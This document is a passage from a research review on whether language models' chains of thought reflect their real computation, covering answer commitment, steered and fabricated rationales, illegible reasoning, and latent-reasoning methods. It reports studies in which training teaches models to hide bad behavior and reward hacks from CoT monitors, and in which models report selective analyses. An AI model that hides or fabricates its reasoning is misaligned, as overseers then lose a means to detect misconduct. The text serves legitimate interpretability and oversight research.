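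$$\tilde{\mathbf x}_t=\mathbf x_t+\alpha\,\mathbf w$$

A positive α pushes the model toward "yes" and a negative one toward "no". These pushes changed answers more often than pushes of the same size in an unrelated direction. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, a conference abstract of the same work, reports that they flipped over 50% of answers. The full paper reports only that they often did, which seems wiser, because a model disrupted enough to answer at random would also flip half of its yes-or-no answers. The comparison with the unrelated direction makes the result convincing. The pushes also acted on the tokens that stated the answer, so some of the effect may have bypassed the reasoning.

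Under this pressure, the models wrote something close to fabricated rationales. One model, pushed toward calling a sentence about Lionel Messi shooting a free throw plausible, wrote that Messi is a basketball player. Others stated true premises and drew the opposite conclusion, for instance that limes are the cheapest fruit and so the statement "Limes is the cheapest" is implausible. A judge model classified 200 such responses and found that 47 had only a false premise, 40 had only a conclusion that didn't follow, and 108 had both. These results show that the models can invent premises for an answer imposed on them, but provide little evidence of how often they do so without that pressure.

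GPT-OSS-20B, the only reasoning model Cox and colleagues tested, gave quite different results. Its answers were much less predictable before the chain of thought on every task except anachronisms, and steering its activations had a negligible effect even on that task. They suspect that the written reasoning does more to determine the answer in reasoning models.

### Following commitment step by step

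The average figure most favorable to the idea that CoTs are often a show comes from Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*. They tested nine open-weight models on seven benchmarks of mathematics, logic, planning and science. At each step of a CoT, they used a method called the logit lens, which takes a hidden state from inside the network and converts it into word probabilities as if it had come from the last layer. If the correct answer had a probability *p_t* above 0.3 at step *t*, they counted the model as committed. They then compared this with *y_t*, which is 1 if the correct answer has already appeared in the text and 0 if it hasn't:

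$$\text{agreement}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb 1\big[\,\mathbb 1(p_t>0.3)=y_t\,\big]$$

Suppose a chain of thought has ten steps, and the model commits to an answer at step 3 but the text doesn't give it until step 8. The two signals disagree on steps 3 to 7, so agreement is 50%. Average agreement across all models and benchmarks was 61.9%.

This agreement is low, but it doesn't mean that 38.1% of the steps are fabricated, because the signals also disagree when the text mentions the answer and the logit lens fails to detect it. The lens does seem to miss some commitments. Patchscopes, another method for reading hidden states, agreed with it on about 75% of steps, and in nearly all the disagreements, only Patchscopes found a commitment. The scores also vary widely within one model family. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, agreement was 89.5% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model,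 19.3% for the 14-billion one and 89.7% for the 32-billion one. These differences are hard to explain by reasoning alone and may have more to do with how the models format their answers.

Li and colleagues sorted the disagreements between the text and the internal signal into five overlapping types. In the most common, "confabulated continuation" (58.0%), the reasoning step hardly changes the internal signal. They interpret these steps as reasoning that continues after the model has settled on its answer. "Confabulated" refers only to this timing. The sentences may still be true, and they may have effects that the logit lens can't detect.

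The researchers did test whether the text mattered. Replacing it at steps that were purely of this type changed final accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, while replacing neighboring or random steps lowered accuracy more. Cutting the CoT at such a step also gave 7.8 points higher accuracy than cutting it at a random one. These tests are good evidence that much of this text is unnecessary for the answer, but they are less informative about whether the model had committed early. In 85% of cases, the steps occurred without what the researchers call premature convergence, where the model settles on an answer at least two steps before stating it. At some of these steps, the signal may have stayed flat for another reason.

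A further experiment edited the hidden state **h** directly, using the direction **d** associated with the answer word:

$$\tilde{\mathbf h}=\mathbf h-\alpha(\mathbf h\cdot\mathbf d)\,\mathbf d$$

With α = 1, this removes the answer's component, but with α = 10 it replaces the component with one nine times as large in the opposite direction, which is more like pushing the model away from the answer. The researchers tried strengths from 1 to 10 and reported the one with the largest effect. A version of Qwen trained on R1's reasoning switched between right and wrong answers on up to 55% of planning problems, but the researchers tested models of that size on only 20 problems. The signal probably influences answers, though 55% may well overstate how much.

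### Less is settled in advance on hard problems

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, used forced answering on mathematics in 11 languages. They tested three Qwen models trained on R1's reasoning. One benchmark, MGSM, has 250 grade-school problems, and the other consists of translated problems from the AIME competition. For each fraction *r* of the CoT, they measured the accuracy *a*(*r*) of the forced answers and the share *g*(*r*) of correct ones that the text had already stated. Their score counts only correct answers that the model couldn't simply have copied:

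$$\text{latent reasoning score}=\int_0^1 a(r)\,\big(1-g(r)\big)\,dr$$

In English, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 0.38 on MGSM to 0.03 on AIME, and the 32-billion model's fell from 0.53 to 0.06. The drop partly reflects the difficulty of AIME, since a model that gets few answers right can't score highly. Dividing each score by the total area under the accuracy curve corrects for this. For both models, correct answers that hadn't yet appeared in the text then account for a little over 70% of the total on MGSM and about a third on AIME. This share falls by roughly half on the harder problems, compared with about 90% for the uncorrected scores.

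Early answers were also less common in languages with little training data. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.08 on the same grade-school problems in Swahili. Liu and colleagues found that the correct answer emerged through the layers in much the same way in every language, so the models don't seem to use a different mechanism for languages with little training data.

A model could answer early because it has memorized the benchmark. To test this, the researchers changed one number in questions that the models had answered without reasoning. The models still gave the old answer around 30% of the time, although that answer was still right for about a tenth of the edited questions. When the researchers paraphrased the questions instead, accuracy without reasoning was usually above 70%. Some early answers are probably memorized, but most don't seem to be.

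The studies by Boppana, Cox and Liu all suggest that more of a model's actual computation happens in the text when the model needs the text. Li and colleagues found something closer to the opposite. In their results, the text agreed less with the model's internal commitment where the CoT improved accuracy more, with a correlation of −0.42. That result depends heavily on ProsQA, a planning benchmark where agreement was very low and the CoT very useful. A rank-based correlation was weaker (−0.25) and not statistically significant. The other three studies seem more reliable on this point because many things can lower Li and colleagues' agreement score.

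### Unreadable text and the pressure toward polish

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* seemed to show in 2025 that several models trained on outcomes don't write fluent CoTs. This suggests that training doesn't generally push models toward reasoning that looks good. Among the 14 models tested, R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often wrote nonsense, while Claude models were more readable. Harder questions produced less readable text, and so did larger models trained in the same way. Accuracy fell by 53% when the CoT was cut off where it became hard to read, so what followed apparently helped the model.

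The result for R1 has not held up well. In *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist reran the experiment with the same code but a different company hosting the model. The judge's average illegibility score fell from 4.31 to 2.28, and no responses scored 7 or more, compared with 20.3% of the original responses. The new host's version also got fewer answers wrong, 28.8% compared with 40.3%, which suggests that the original host had been running a damaged copy.

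The study's author accepted this and agreed that some of the paper's claims lack good evidence. The author still thinks that models may get some use from unreadable text, even if readable text would serve them better, and expects, without much confidence, that the QwQ results depend less on the host. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes similar trouble reproducing unreadable reasoning in open models, as well as problems with using AI judges to detect it. There is also no agreed measure of legibility. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) judge a CoT by how it affects weaker models that have to use it, which a judge looking for gibberish would not capture.

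Better examples of strange reasoning come from R1-Zero, which mixed languages, and OpenAI's o3, which wrote phrases like "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Commenters on *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought* disagree about the reason. Some think that words drift from their usual meanings when nothing rewards a model for keeping to them. Others blame a poor starting point or faulty training, and point out that models from most other developers write much plainer English. One commenter who had studied o3's reasoning reported that the worst repetition appeared only after safety training, which included direct fine-tuning of the chain of thought. If so, training a chain of thought directly can also make it harder to read.

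Even without the R1 result, these cases are evidence against a general pressure toward polished reasoning. As the objective with λ = 0 would predict, a reward for correct answers doesn't by itself produce attractive reasoning. But the cases are consistent with the narrower claim that graders produce polish when they see the CoT. Claude's readable reasoning might be an example. According to the same discussion, Anthropic trained directly on CoTs before Claude 4.5 and used reasoning from those earlier models to start off later ones.

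### Causes other than a reward for looks

Some mismatch probably comes from how transformers work. Barez and colleagues argue that a network can follow several routes to an answer in parallel, while a written explanation has to present one step after another. Researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining stored approximate sums with exact calculation, but when asked how it had done this, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying digits. This was a final explanation rather than a chain of thought, and imitation of human explanations seems enough to account for the model's answer.

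Parallel routes also make it harder to interpret experiments that remove text. Suppose a model writes "144 = 12 × 12" and still gives 12 as the square root of 144 after someone deletes that step. The model may never have used the step, or it may have used it the first time and recalled the answer from memory the second time.

Even without a grader who likes the style, a model could commit to an answer early because doing so is efficient, and then keep writing. Cox and colleagues argue that a model with a confident answer gains little by deriving it again, and may do better to ignore a derivation that contradicts it, because the derivation could contain a mistake. Boppana and colleagues add that outcome rewards usually favor relevant and accurate text but do little to discourage length or obscurity. A model can therefore keep writing long after it has finished reasoning, and some of this text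 may be vestigial reasoning that was once useful.

It is hard to establish whether fabrication occurs without such a grader. The models that Turpin and Cox tested wrote their reasoning as part of the reply, so any training that graded their replies graded the reasoning too. R1 doesn't settle the question either, because DeepSeek trained it with a mixture of rewards. Hiding the CoT from the grader also doesn't remove all pressure on it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that training only on outputs can still teach a model to hide bad behavior in its CoT. This happens partly because habits learned for outputs carry over to the reasoning, and partly because safe-looking reasoning can make safe-looking outputs more likely, so training reinforces that reasoning too.

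The chess experiment by Kim and colleagues gives cleaner evidence, because its models began to contradict their own analysis when training rewarded only the chosen move. Given this result and the explanations from architecture and efficiency, rewarding good-looking reasoning is at most one of several causes of the mismatch. It could still be an important cause in models whose developers graded the chain of thought.

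If models write unnecessary text because they already know the answer, they should write more of it on easy questions. The worked example suggests that rewarding reasoning for how it looks would have the same effect. The difference between easy and hard questions therefore can't show how important each cause is.

Comparisons between finished models have a similar problem. R1 mentions hints far more often than V3, but its training added both worked examples and reinforcement learning, and its longer CoTs give it more chances to mention them. Li and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison by pairing Qwen2.5 models with versions trained on R1's reasoning. Agreement between text and internal commitment hardly changed at 7 billion parameters, rose by 5.6 percentage points at 14 billion and fell by 10.6 at 32 billion. Excluding MMLU-Pro, the drop at 32 billion was only 1.2 points. The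 models in each pair also differ in several parts of their training, so even a consistent change wouldn't have shown which part caused it.

To isolate the effect of rewarding how the CoT looks, researchers would have to train copies of one model on the same problems, grade the CoT in only some copies, and use probes to test whether the graded copies settle on answers earlier or invent more explanations. Google's small Gemini run made this comparison, but it measured how often the model mentioned its hacks, not when it settled on its answers.

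## Whether readable reasoning costs accuracy in mathematics and science

In most direct comparisons on mathematics, models that write out their reasoning are at least as accurate as models of the same size that reason in vectors, though they take longer. Researchers have narrowed the accuracy gap most by training the vectors to match written steps.

Other experiments suggest that a reasoning trace can help a model even when the trace is invalid or hard for people to follow. Requiring readable text might therefore reduce accuracy somewhat, but these experiments don't show that directly.

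### Learning from another maze's reasoning

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam et al. trained models to find paths through mazes, where a program can check the reasoning as well as the answer. Each maze is a grid of 30 × 30 cells. A standard search algorithm called A* finds a path by repeatedly exploring the cell *n* with the lowest score:

$$f(n)=g(n)+h(n)$$

Here *g*(*n*) is the number of steps taken to reach the cell, and *h*(*n*) is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. The researchers had A* print a line whenever it listed a cell for exploration or finished with one. They used these printouts as training traces, and a second program could check every line of the traces the models later wrote.

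The models had about 380 million parameters and started from random weights, so they knew no human language. Some learned from 500,000 mazes, each with its correct trace and path. Others got the same mazes and correct paths, but each trace came from a different maze. The swapped traces had the right format but described the wrong walls, start and goal. A baseline model learned from the paths alone. The researchers tested every model on 1,000 mazes of each kind:

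| Mazes used in training | Traces used in training | Correct paths, same kind of maze | Correct paths, cave-like mazes | Valid traces among correct answers, same kind of maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors without loops | None | 10.0% | 0.1% | – |
| Corridors without loops | Correct | 79.9% | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| Corridors without loops | Swapped | 83.3% | 11.7% | 0% |
| Randomly placed walls | Correct | 56.2% | 62.1% | 81.1% |
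| Randomly placed walls | Swapped | 89.1% | 95.4% | 0% |

Traces clearly helped, even when they were about the wrong maze. The 3.4-point advantage of swapped traces in the corridor mazes could be chance, but the 33-point advantages in the second group are far too large to be. Swapped traces may have done better because a model trained on correct traces has to imitate A* accurately over thousands of tokens, and a mistake can mislead it. In many cases, models wrote up to the 32,000-token limit without reaching a valid solution.

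As the researchers swapped a larger share of the traces, accuracy fell and then rose again. They conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. Perhaps a model can learn to ignore the content of traces when they are always irrelevant, but not when they are sometimes right.

Irrelevant text can help because each extra token gives the model another forward pass, and the model can do useful work in its vectors while writing about the wrong maze. But only written tokens carry late results back to early layers, so tokens that contain nothing about the problem add parallel computation without allowing a longer chain of dependent steps. The answer to a maze is itself a long list of moves, so the model can carry its progress forward as it writes them. Irrelevant traces would probably be much less useful for a long calculation whose answer is a single number, because the model can't carry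 its progress forward by writing the answer.

Reinforcement learning on correct answers also weakened the link between trace and answer in one of the two kinds of maze. For the model trained on correct traces of mazes with random walls, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct answers with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. In the corridor mazes, nearly all correct answers still had valid traces.

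Valmeekam et al. also describe trace length as largely unrelated to problem difficulty. That holds for unfamiliar mazes, where the rank correlation between the model's trace length and that of A* was 0.02. The correlation was 0.98 on the kind of maze the model had trained on, which the researchers think reflects the training data rather than a general ability to put more effort into harder problems.

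It is unclear how far these results apply to large language models. The researchers fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in the same three ways and found largely consistent results, but they acknowledge that these are harder to interpret because the model's earlier training is unknown. A model trained on billions of pages of text can use the meanings of words in ways that a model trained only on mazes can't. The maze experiments show that valid reasoning isn't always necessary for a correct answer, but they don't show that a frontier model would be better at mathematics if its written reasoning made no sense.

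### The traces people find hardest to follow

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared how well traces train models with how well people understand them. The task was to answer questions about events that overlap in time, using facts in a short passage. They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on 3,798 questions and tested them on 950 others. Each model learned separately from four kinds of trace:

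- DeepSeek-R1's own reasoning, kept only where its answer was right
- summaries of that reasoning in under 100 words, written by GPT-4o-mini
- explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote afterward
- correct traces that a program generated by picking out the relevant facts

R1's reasoning produced the most accurate model in three of the four cases, the exception being Qwen3-8B. The program's correct traces were among the least effective.

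The researchers then recruited 25 people for each kind of trace, or 100 in total (the paper also gives a figure of 125). Each person rated five examples on a five-point scale. People rated R1's traces lowest on every measure of interpretability. On whether they could follow each step without confusion, R1's traces scored 3.46 and the program's traces scored 4.84. On mental demand, where lower is better, R1's traces scored 4.65 and the program's scored 2.31.

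This shows that the best text for training is not always the easiest for people to read. But R1's traces are also longer than the others, which gives a model more computation, and they may include useful checks and alternatives that a summary leaves out. To measure how readability itself affects accuracy, researchers would have to compare clear and confusing traces with the same length and content.

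The ratings also don't show whether the traces were faithful in the sense used here, that is, whether they reflected the model's computation. The questions on faithfulness covered only whether the reasoning had gaps and whether it agreed with the passage. An automated monitor might still detect cheating in a trace that tires a human reader.

Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should use traces only to improve performance and should produce separate explanations for users. Those explanations might be clearer, but separating them from the traces would not prevent fabrication, because graders could still reward a polished but false explanation.

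### Whether a trace is a record of thought

Kambhampati and colleagues conclude more broadly that people shouldn't read traces as thoughts at all. They accept that writing a trace makes models more accurate, but they object to the assumption that the trace leads to the answer in a way that a user can follow and check. They think this assumption leads researchers to pursue the wrong questions, such as how to make traces more interpretable.

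Kambhampati and colleagues' best-known example is the "aha" in R1's reasoning, which DeepSeek presented as a striking moment of insight. They reply that a person says "aha" after a sudden change in their mind, whereas the model's next forward pass differs from the last only because it has one more token in its input. They speculate that reasoning traces act as a scaffold that helps a model fit the solutions.

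This seems right as a warning against taking the words literally, but too strong if it means they carry no information. Boppana and colleagues found that R1's written changes of mind were about twice as common in responses where it hadn't been confident throughout. The maze results are weak evidence about such cases because the researchers deliberately trained some models on traces unrelated to the problem.

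The position paper doesn't cover explanations written after the reasoning ends. It also excludes tool calls, such as a request to run a program, because these have to mean something outside the model. So even on this view, an overseer can take some of a model's text at face value.

### Grade-school mathematics

Most direct comparisons of latent and readable reasoning use GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The models usually train on a version with 385,000 problems whose solutions contain only equations, such as 12 × 3 = 36.

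On this task, Coconut becomes unstable when it uses more continuous thoughts. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, added continuous thoughts one at a time. Accuracy generally improved up to four but collapsed to 12.5% at five. In the failed model, the vectors had become nearly identical to one another. They still encoded numbers but had lost almost all information about whether to add, subtract, multiply or divide.

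The researchers attribute this to Coconut's training, which doesn't specify which vector should represent which step. Their solution, SIM-CoT, adds a second network during training. For each vector, this network must write out the corresponding step of the solution, and training uses its errors to adjust the vector. The network isn't needed after training, so it doesn't slow the model down. SIM-CoT raised Coconut's accuracy on GPT-2 from 36.6% to 44.8%, slightly better than readable reasoning. On larger models, it improved CODI, but CODI remained well behind readable reasoning.

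Fan, Svete and Lee (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, narrowed the gap further with a method called LOTUS. Instead of producing its vectors one after another, the model places 150 of them after the question and refines them all together over six loops. The 150 positions form six blocks of 25, one block for each step of a typical solution. With **E** for the starting vectors and **h** for the refined ones, each loop *t* computes:

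$$\mathbf h^{(t)}=f_\theta\big(\mathbf E+\mathbf h^{(t-1)}\mid\text{question}\big)$$

The training loss is the sum of a penalty for getting the answer wrong and a penalty for every vector that fails to predict the matching token of the written solution. The model doesn't have to print those tokens when it answers a question.

Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos (2026), in *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*, took a different approach. Their method, FLaRe, first trains a network to compress a written solution into a code **z** of eight vectors. A second model then learns to produce such a code from the question. During training, it sees mixtures of the code and random noise **ε**, where *t* runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (the finished code):

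$$\mathbf z_t=(1-t)\,\boldsymbol\varepsilon+t\,\mathbf z$$

The model learns to predict **z** − **ε**, the direction from the noise to the code. To answer a question, it starts from pure noise and moves toward a code in small steps. Different noise leads to different lines of reasoning, and more steps can refine the code.

The table compares the accuracy of these methods on GSM8K with that of readable reasoning in the same base model. It also gives the average number of tokens or the time spent on reasoning, with the latent method first.

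| Method | Model size | Latent | Readable | Cost, latent and readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIM-CoT with Coconut | 124 million | 44.8% | 42.7% | 12.2 and 27.6 tokens |
| SIM-CoT with CODI | 1 billion | 56.1% | 58.4% | 13.2 and 25.3 tokens |
| SIM-CoT with CODI | 3 billion | 62.3% | 71.5% | 7.2 and 27.7 tokens |
| SIM-CoT with CODI | 8 billion | 64.1% | 71.7% | 7.2 and 27.4 tokens |
| LOTUS, equations | 3 billion | 70.0% | 71.5% | 133 and 339 milliseconds |
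| LOTUS, full sentences | 3 billion | 68.1% | 68.4% | 141 and 964 milliseconds |
| FLaRe | 0.5 billion | 53.8% | 59.7% | – |
| FLaRe | 1 billion | 59.1% | 62.5% | About 3.9 times as fast in a separate test |
| FLaRe | 3 billion | 65.2% | 72.4% | – |

Readable reasoning was more accurate in every comparison except the one with GPT-2, a 2019 model. LOTUS scored within 1.5 points of readable reasoning on equations, or about 20 of the 1,319 test questions, and within 0.3 points on full sentences. Adding CODI's training method to LOTUS reduced the gap on equations to 0.9 points.

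These gaps depend partly on how well researchers trained the readable model. For Llama-3.2-1B with readable reasoning, Wei and colleagues report a score of 58.4%, Ouali and colleagues report 62.5%, and Cui, Dai and colleagues report 61.7% in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026). This four-point range is larger than the remaining gap for LOTUS. The readable scores in the LOTUS comparison are identical to those in *SIM-CoT*, so a better-trained readable model might have outscored LOTUS by more.

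Ouali and colleagues report that FLaRe reaches 97% of the accuracy of readable reasoning in about a quarter of the time, but this headline figure comes from a separate speed test. In the main comparison, it reached 95% with the 1-billion-parameter model and 90% with the other two. FLaRe was also trained on extra solutions and questions that most of the other latent methods didn't use.

Latent methods did better than readable reasoning on some problems outside their training data. At 8 billion parameters, SIM-CoT averaged 65.2% on three other sets of word problems, compared with 62.6% for readable reasoning. Most of the advantage came from SVAMP, a set of simple problems with small variations, where SIM-CoT led by 6.3 points. On GSM-Hard, which uses larger numbers, the two were almost equal. LOTUS showed a similar pattern, but FLaRe did worse than readable reasoning on SVAMP at every model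 size.

### Why written steps help the vectors

The experiments suggest that vectors work better the more they resemble words, which one might not expect if words held these models back. The looped model in LOTUS got 63.3% of the problems right without any training signal from written steps, and 70.0% when its vectors were trained to predict those steps. SIM-CoT also improved with this kind of training.

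FLaRe gives a more direct example. The model can answer immediately from its code, or a separate network can write the code out as a solution and take the answer from that text. In a test of the 1-billion-parameter model, the immediate answers were right 59.1% of the time and the written ones 62.6%, about the same as ordinary readable reasoning. Part of the gain may come from the larger size of the network that writes the solution, which has 3 billion parameters. But Ouali and colleagues also point out that writing one token at a time can turn a slightly wrong code into a well-formed solution.

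FLaRe's accuracy fell by about 10 points when it compressed solutions written in full sentences instead of equations, and the network could reproduce fewer than half of those solutions exactly. This supports the view of Hao and colleagues that many words in a written solution contribute little to the reasoning. A developer could remove those words and still have equations people can read.

Every method in the table learned from readable solutions to simple problems, so the experiments couldn't reveal a way of reasoning that is better than the written one but can't be put into words. A model that developed its own latent reasoning through reinforcement learning might find one.

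The readable models in these tests also wrote far less than current reasoning models do, only about 27 tokens per problem. Qwen3-14B, a larger model trained to reason at length, writes about 880 tokens per problem on GSM8K and gets 92.7% of the problems right. It isn't clear whether six or eight vectors, or even 150, could replace that much text.

### Turning speed into accuracy

A faster method could make up for lower accuracy by trying each problem several times. Cui and colleagues tested this with an improved version of Coconut on GPT-2. They let the model take some steps in vectors and then sampled 100 continuations in words. For comparison, a model that reasons in words wrote the same number of steps without randomness before sampling began.

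After one latent step, at least one of the 100 attempts was right on 82.3% of problems, compared with 62.2% after one written step. But when the researchers took the most common answer, the two scored almost the same, at 44.2% and 44.1%. After five steps, the latent version scored lower, at 39.4% compared with 43.6%. The vectors seem to keep more possibilities open, as Hao and colleagues had hoped, but the model is no better at choosing among them.

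The comparison also puts the readable model at a disadvantage, because all 100 of its attempts began with the same steps, which already limited it to one approach. Sampling its text from the start would probably have produced more variety. The latent version also gave fewer different answers as it took more steps, which a true breadth-first search would not do.

FLaRe had slightly more success. With 16 attempts, the chance of at least one correct answer was 14.7 points higher than with a single attempt, while choosing the most common answer raised accuracy by 1.8 points. Both figures use the answers that the separate network wrote out.

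Cui and colleagues also compared four latent methods on ProsQA, the set of logic problems from the Coconut experiments. With Llama-3.2-1B, all four scored at least 98.2%, compared with 90.6% for readable reasoning. Three of the four scored about the same with no latent steps, so their advantage probably came from a shortcut in the questions rather than from latent reasoning.

A shorter wait does not always mean less computation. LOTUS refines 150 vectors over six loops, about 900 updates in total, while the readable model writes about 28 tokens. LOTUS is faster because a graphics chip can work on many positions at once. Fan and colleagues measured the speed with one question at a time, when the chip has capacity to spare. A company that serves many users at once might save much less time.

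### Larger models and harder problems

In *LoopCoder-v2*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested recurrent depth at a much larger scale. They trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 18 trillion tokens of text and code, varying only how many times the models run their layers. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, accuracy rose from 43.0% with one pass to 64.4% with two, then fell to 27.6% with three and 22.4% with four.

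The drop may be specific to this design. To run the loops in parallel, the design gives each token in a later loop the previous token's vector instead of its own. The researchers found that this mismatch does about the same harm in every loop, while the benefit of looping shrinks after the second. Ordinary loops don't have the mismatch, but they take longer.

The two-loop model scored 35.4% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, when it relied on loops alone. A version fine-tuned to write out its reasoning as well scored 62.3%. That gain of 26.9 points is much larger than the 8 points the second loop had added on the same test. The extra fine-tuning may account for some of the gain, but Yang and colleagues reasonably describe latent and written reasoning as complementary. A developer can use loops to improve each step and still have the model write the steps down.

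In *LaTER*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined the two differently, letting a model begin reasoning in vectors and then switch to a written chain of thought. In the simplest version, which requires no training, a fixed matrix converts each hidden state into an input for the next step. The model switches to text when its next-word probabilities become very spread out, or when the most likely next token would end its reasoning.

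On AIME 2025, a set of competition problems, this raised the accuracy of Qwen3-14B from 70.0% to 73.3% and reduced the average number of tokens by about a third, from 15,730 to 10,661. The test has only 30 problems, so the gain in accuracy amounts to one more problem solved, 22 instead of 21.

Results for other models and tests suggest that the untrained method has little effect on accuracy overall. When the researchers tried it with three models on seven benchmarks, nine of the 21 scores rose, nine fell and three stayed the same, and the average fell by about 0.3 points. The number of tokens fell in 19 of the 21 cases. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen3-14B gained 3.8 points, but the 32-billion-parameter OLMo model lost 4.0.

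Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3-14B to use the method, with almost 70,000 examples of shortened reasoning. They also trained a text-only version on the same examples, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the latent steps from that of the new data. Each cell gives accuracy and the average number of tokens, including latent steps:

| Test | Original, text only | Retrained, text only | LaTER, untrained | LaTER, trained |
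|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 70.0%, 15,730 | 73.3%, 12,687 | 73.3%, 10,661 | 80.0%, 10,575 |
| MATH-500 | 93.4%, 3,472 | 94.0%, 3,014 | 97.2%, 2,887 | 96.4%, 2,541 |
| GPQA | 62.6%, 6,301 | 61.1%, 5,885 | 60.6%, 4,445 | 63.1%, 3,885 |
| ARC-Challenge | 96.3%, 631 | 95.5%, 578 | 96.5%, 533 | 96.7%, 434 |

The trained version solved two more AIME problems than the retrained text-only model. It also solved 12 more of the 500 problems in MATH-500, which is better evidence of a real gain. It used fewer tokens on every test, and the new data accounts for only part of that reduction.

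LaTER doesn't support giving up readable text, though. Its training examples average about 41 latent steps. If the model uses a similar number on AIME problems, it still writes out more than 99% of its reasoning there. When the researchers made the untrained version take a fixed number of latent steps, accuracy never exceeded 63.3%, and it fell when the model switched to text too late. They conclude that hard problems still benefit from explicit checking.

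### Science questions

Of these comparisons, only LaTER's includes science questions, which come from GPQA and ARC-Challenge, a school-level set. The GPQA scores are consistent with the 198-question Diamond subset. If that subset was used, untrained LaTER answered four fewer questions correctly with Qwen3-14B, and trained LaTER answered one more. Neither difference is large enough to show an effect on accuracy.

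The saving in tokens is much clearer, with the trained version using 38% fewer on GPQA. Untrained LaTER gained 2.0 points on one of the other two models and lost 1.5 on the other. Qwen3-14B was already close to the maximum score on ARC-Challenge, so no method could improve it much.

We can learn little from these results about fully latent reasoning in science, because most of LaTER's reasoning is text. Both benchmarks are also multiple choice, so they don't test whether a model can design an experiment, notice a flaw in its data or decide between two explanations that fit the same results. The comparisons therefore provide no good evidence about whether readable reasoning makes models worse at science.

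### Checking the result instead of the reasoning

A bad trace sometimes doesn't matter, because the answer can be checked without it. Anyone can check a path through a maze by following it from start to goal, even if the model's trace described a different maze.

A person or a model can write a formal proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program then checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If the program accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the stated definitions and assumptions. The check is the same whether the model found the proof through clear reasoning, gibberish or vectors, and a persuasive but false explanation can't make an invalid proof pass.

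People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. If a model defines "prime number" in a way that includes 9, it can give a valid proof of the wrong theorem. People can find this mistake by reading the statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

A correct final number gives much less assurance that the reasoning is sound. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and a model can reach the right one through a mistaken argument or by recognizing the problem. An informal proof is harder to fake than a final number, but it is harder to check because a grader may accept a step that only sounds valid.

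Making many varied attempts is also more useful with a reliable checker, because the checker can pick out a correct answer. The latent version of GPT-2 often had a correct answer among its 100 attempts but couldn't identify it. For a proof, however, the model would have to write out the whole argument in a form the checker can read. Latent reasoning might help it find the argument, but the finished proof would still be text.

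Most scientific claims have no equivalent check. A program can verify a calculation or rerun a statistical analysis, but it can't establish from the text alone that a sample was representative or that an instrument worked properly. Experiments can test a prediction, though some tests take years. Even then, the prediction may be right for the wrong reason, which matters when someone applies the theory to a new case.

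Scientists therefore rely partly on knowing how a result came about. As an invented example, suppose a model tests 20 unrelated hypotheses on the same data and reports only one that passes the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. If none of the hypotheses is true, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 64\%$$

The reported analysis could contain no errors and still mislead readers, because a polished final explanation might not mention the other 19 tests.

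A readable chain of thought might reveal the choices a model makes when analysing data, though it could also leave them out. If the model has to run its analyses with external software, the tool calls provide another record, which remains readable however the model reasons between them. Latent reasoning would hide the choices that don't appear in the tool calls. For example, a model might look at a table, consider several ways to divide the patients into groups and pick the one it expects to give the best result.

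## Whether latent reasoning is more faithful or easier to interpret

Zhu and colleagues claim that the reasoning in their looped Ouro models is causally faithful. They call a thinking process faithful if it is procedurally correct and the answer causally depends on it. They argue that Ouro's sequence of latent states is the causal path to the answer, and that any text decoded from those states is only a readout. The usual test is to alter the states and see whether the answer changes, but they say they couldn't do this.

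Other researchers have run such tests on Coconut and CODI. These models can reach an answer through their latent steps, but they can also compute it directly from the question, which remains in their context. If a model does the latter, its latent steps don't contribute to the answer, just as the note didn't in the warranty example.

### Testing faithfulness without text

A latent model's answer *a* depends on the question *x* and on the latent steps **z**, which the model computes from the question:

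$$a=f\big(x,\mathbf z(x)\big)$$

Researchers can remove some or all of the latent vectors **z**, replace them with others, or edit the question so that correct reasoning leads to a different answer. If the answer stays the same when it should change, the model probably wasn't following the required reasoning.

These tests can mislead. An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model made no use of its latent steps, because it may use them when it has them and reach the answer another way when it doesn't. A changed answer may only mean that the replacement disrupted the model. In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, replacing every latent vector with zeros changed 36.9% of the answers of a Llama-based CODI model, while replacing them with average vectors changed only 0.4%.

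### Steps the answer doesn't need

Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama, each with six latent steps, and then cut the latent reasoning short. On two sets of logic problems, including ProsQA, the models almost always gave the same answer with no latent steps. Models that reasoned in text needed between 47% and 98% of their reasoning on these problems.

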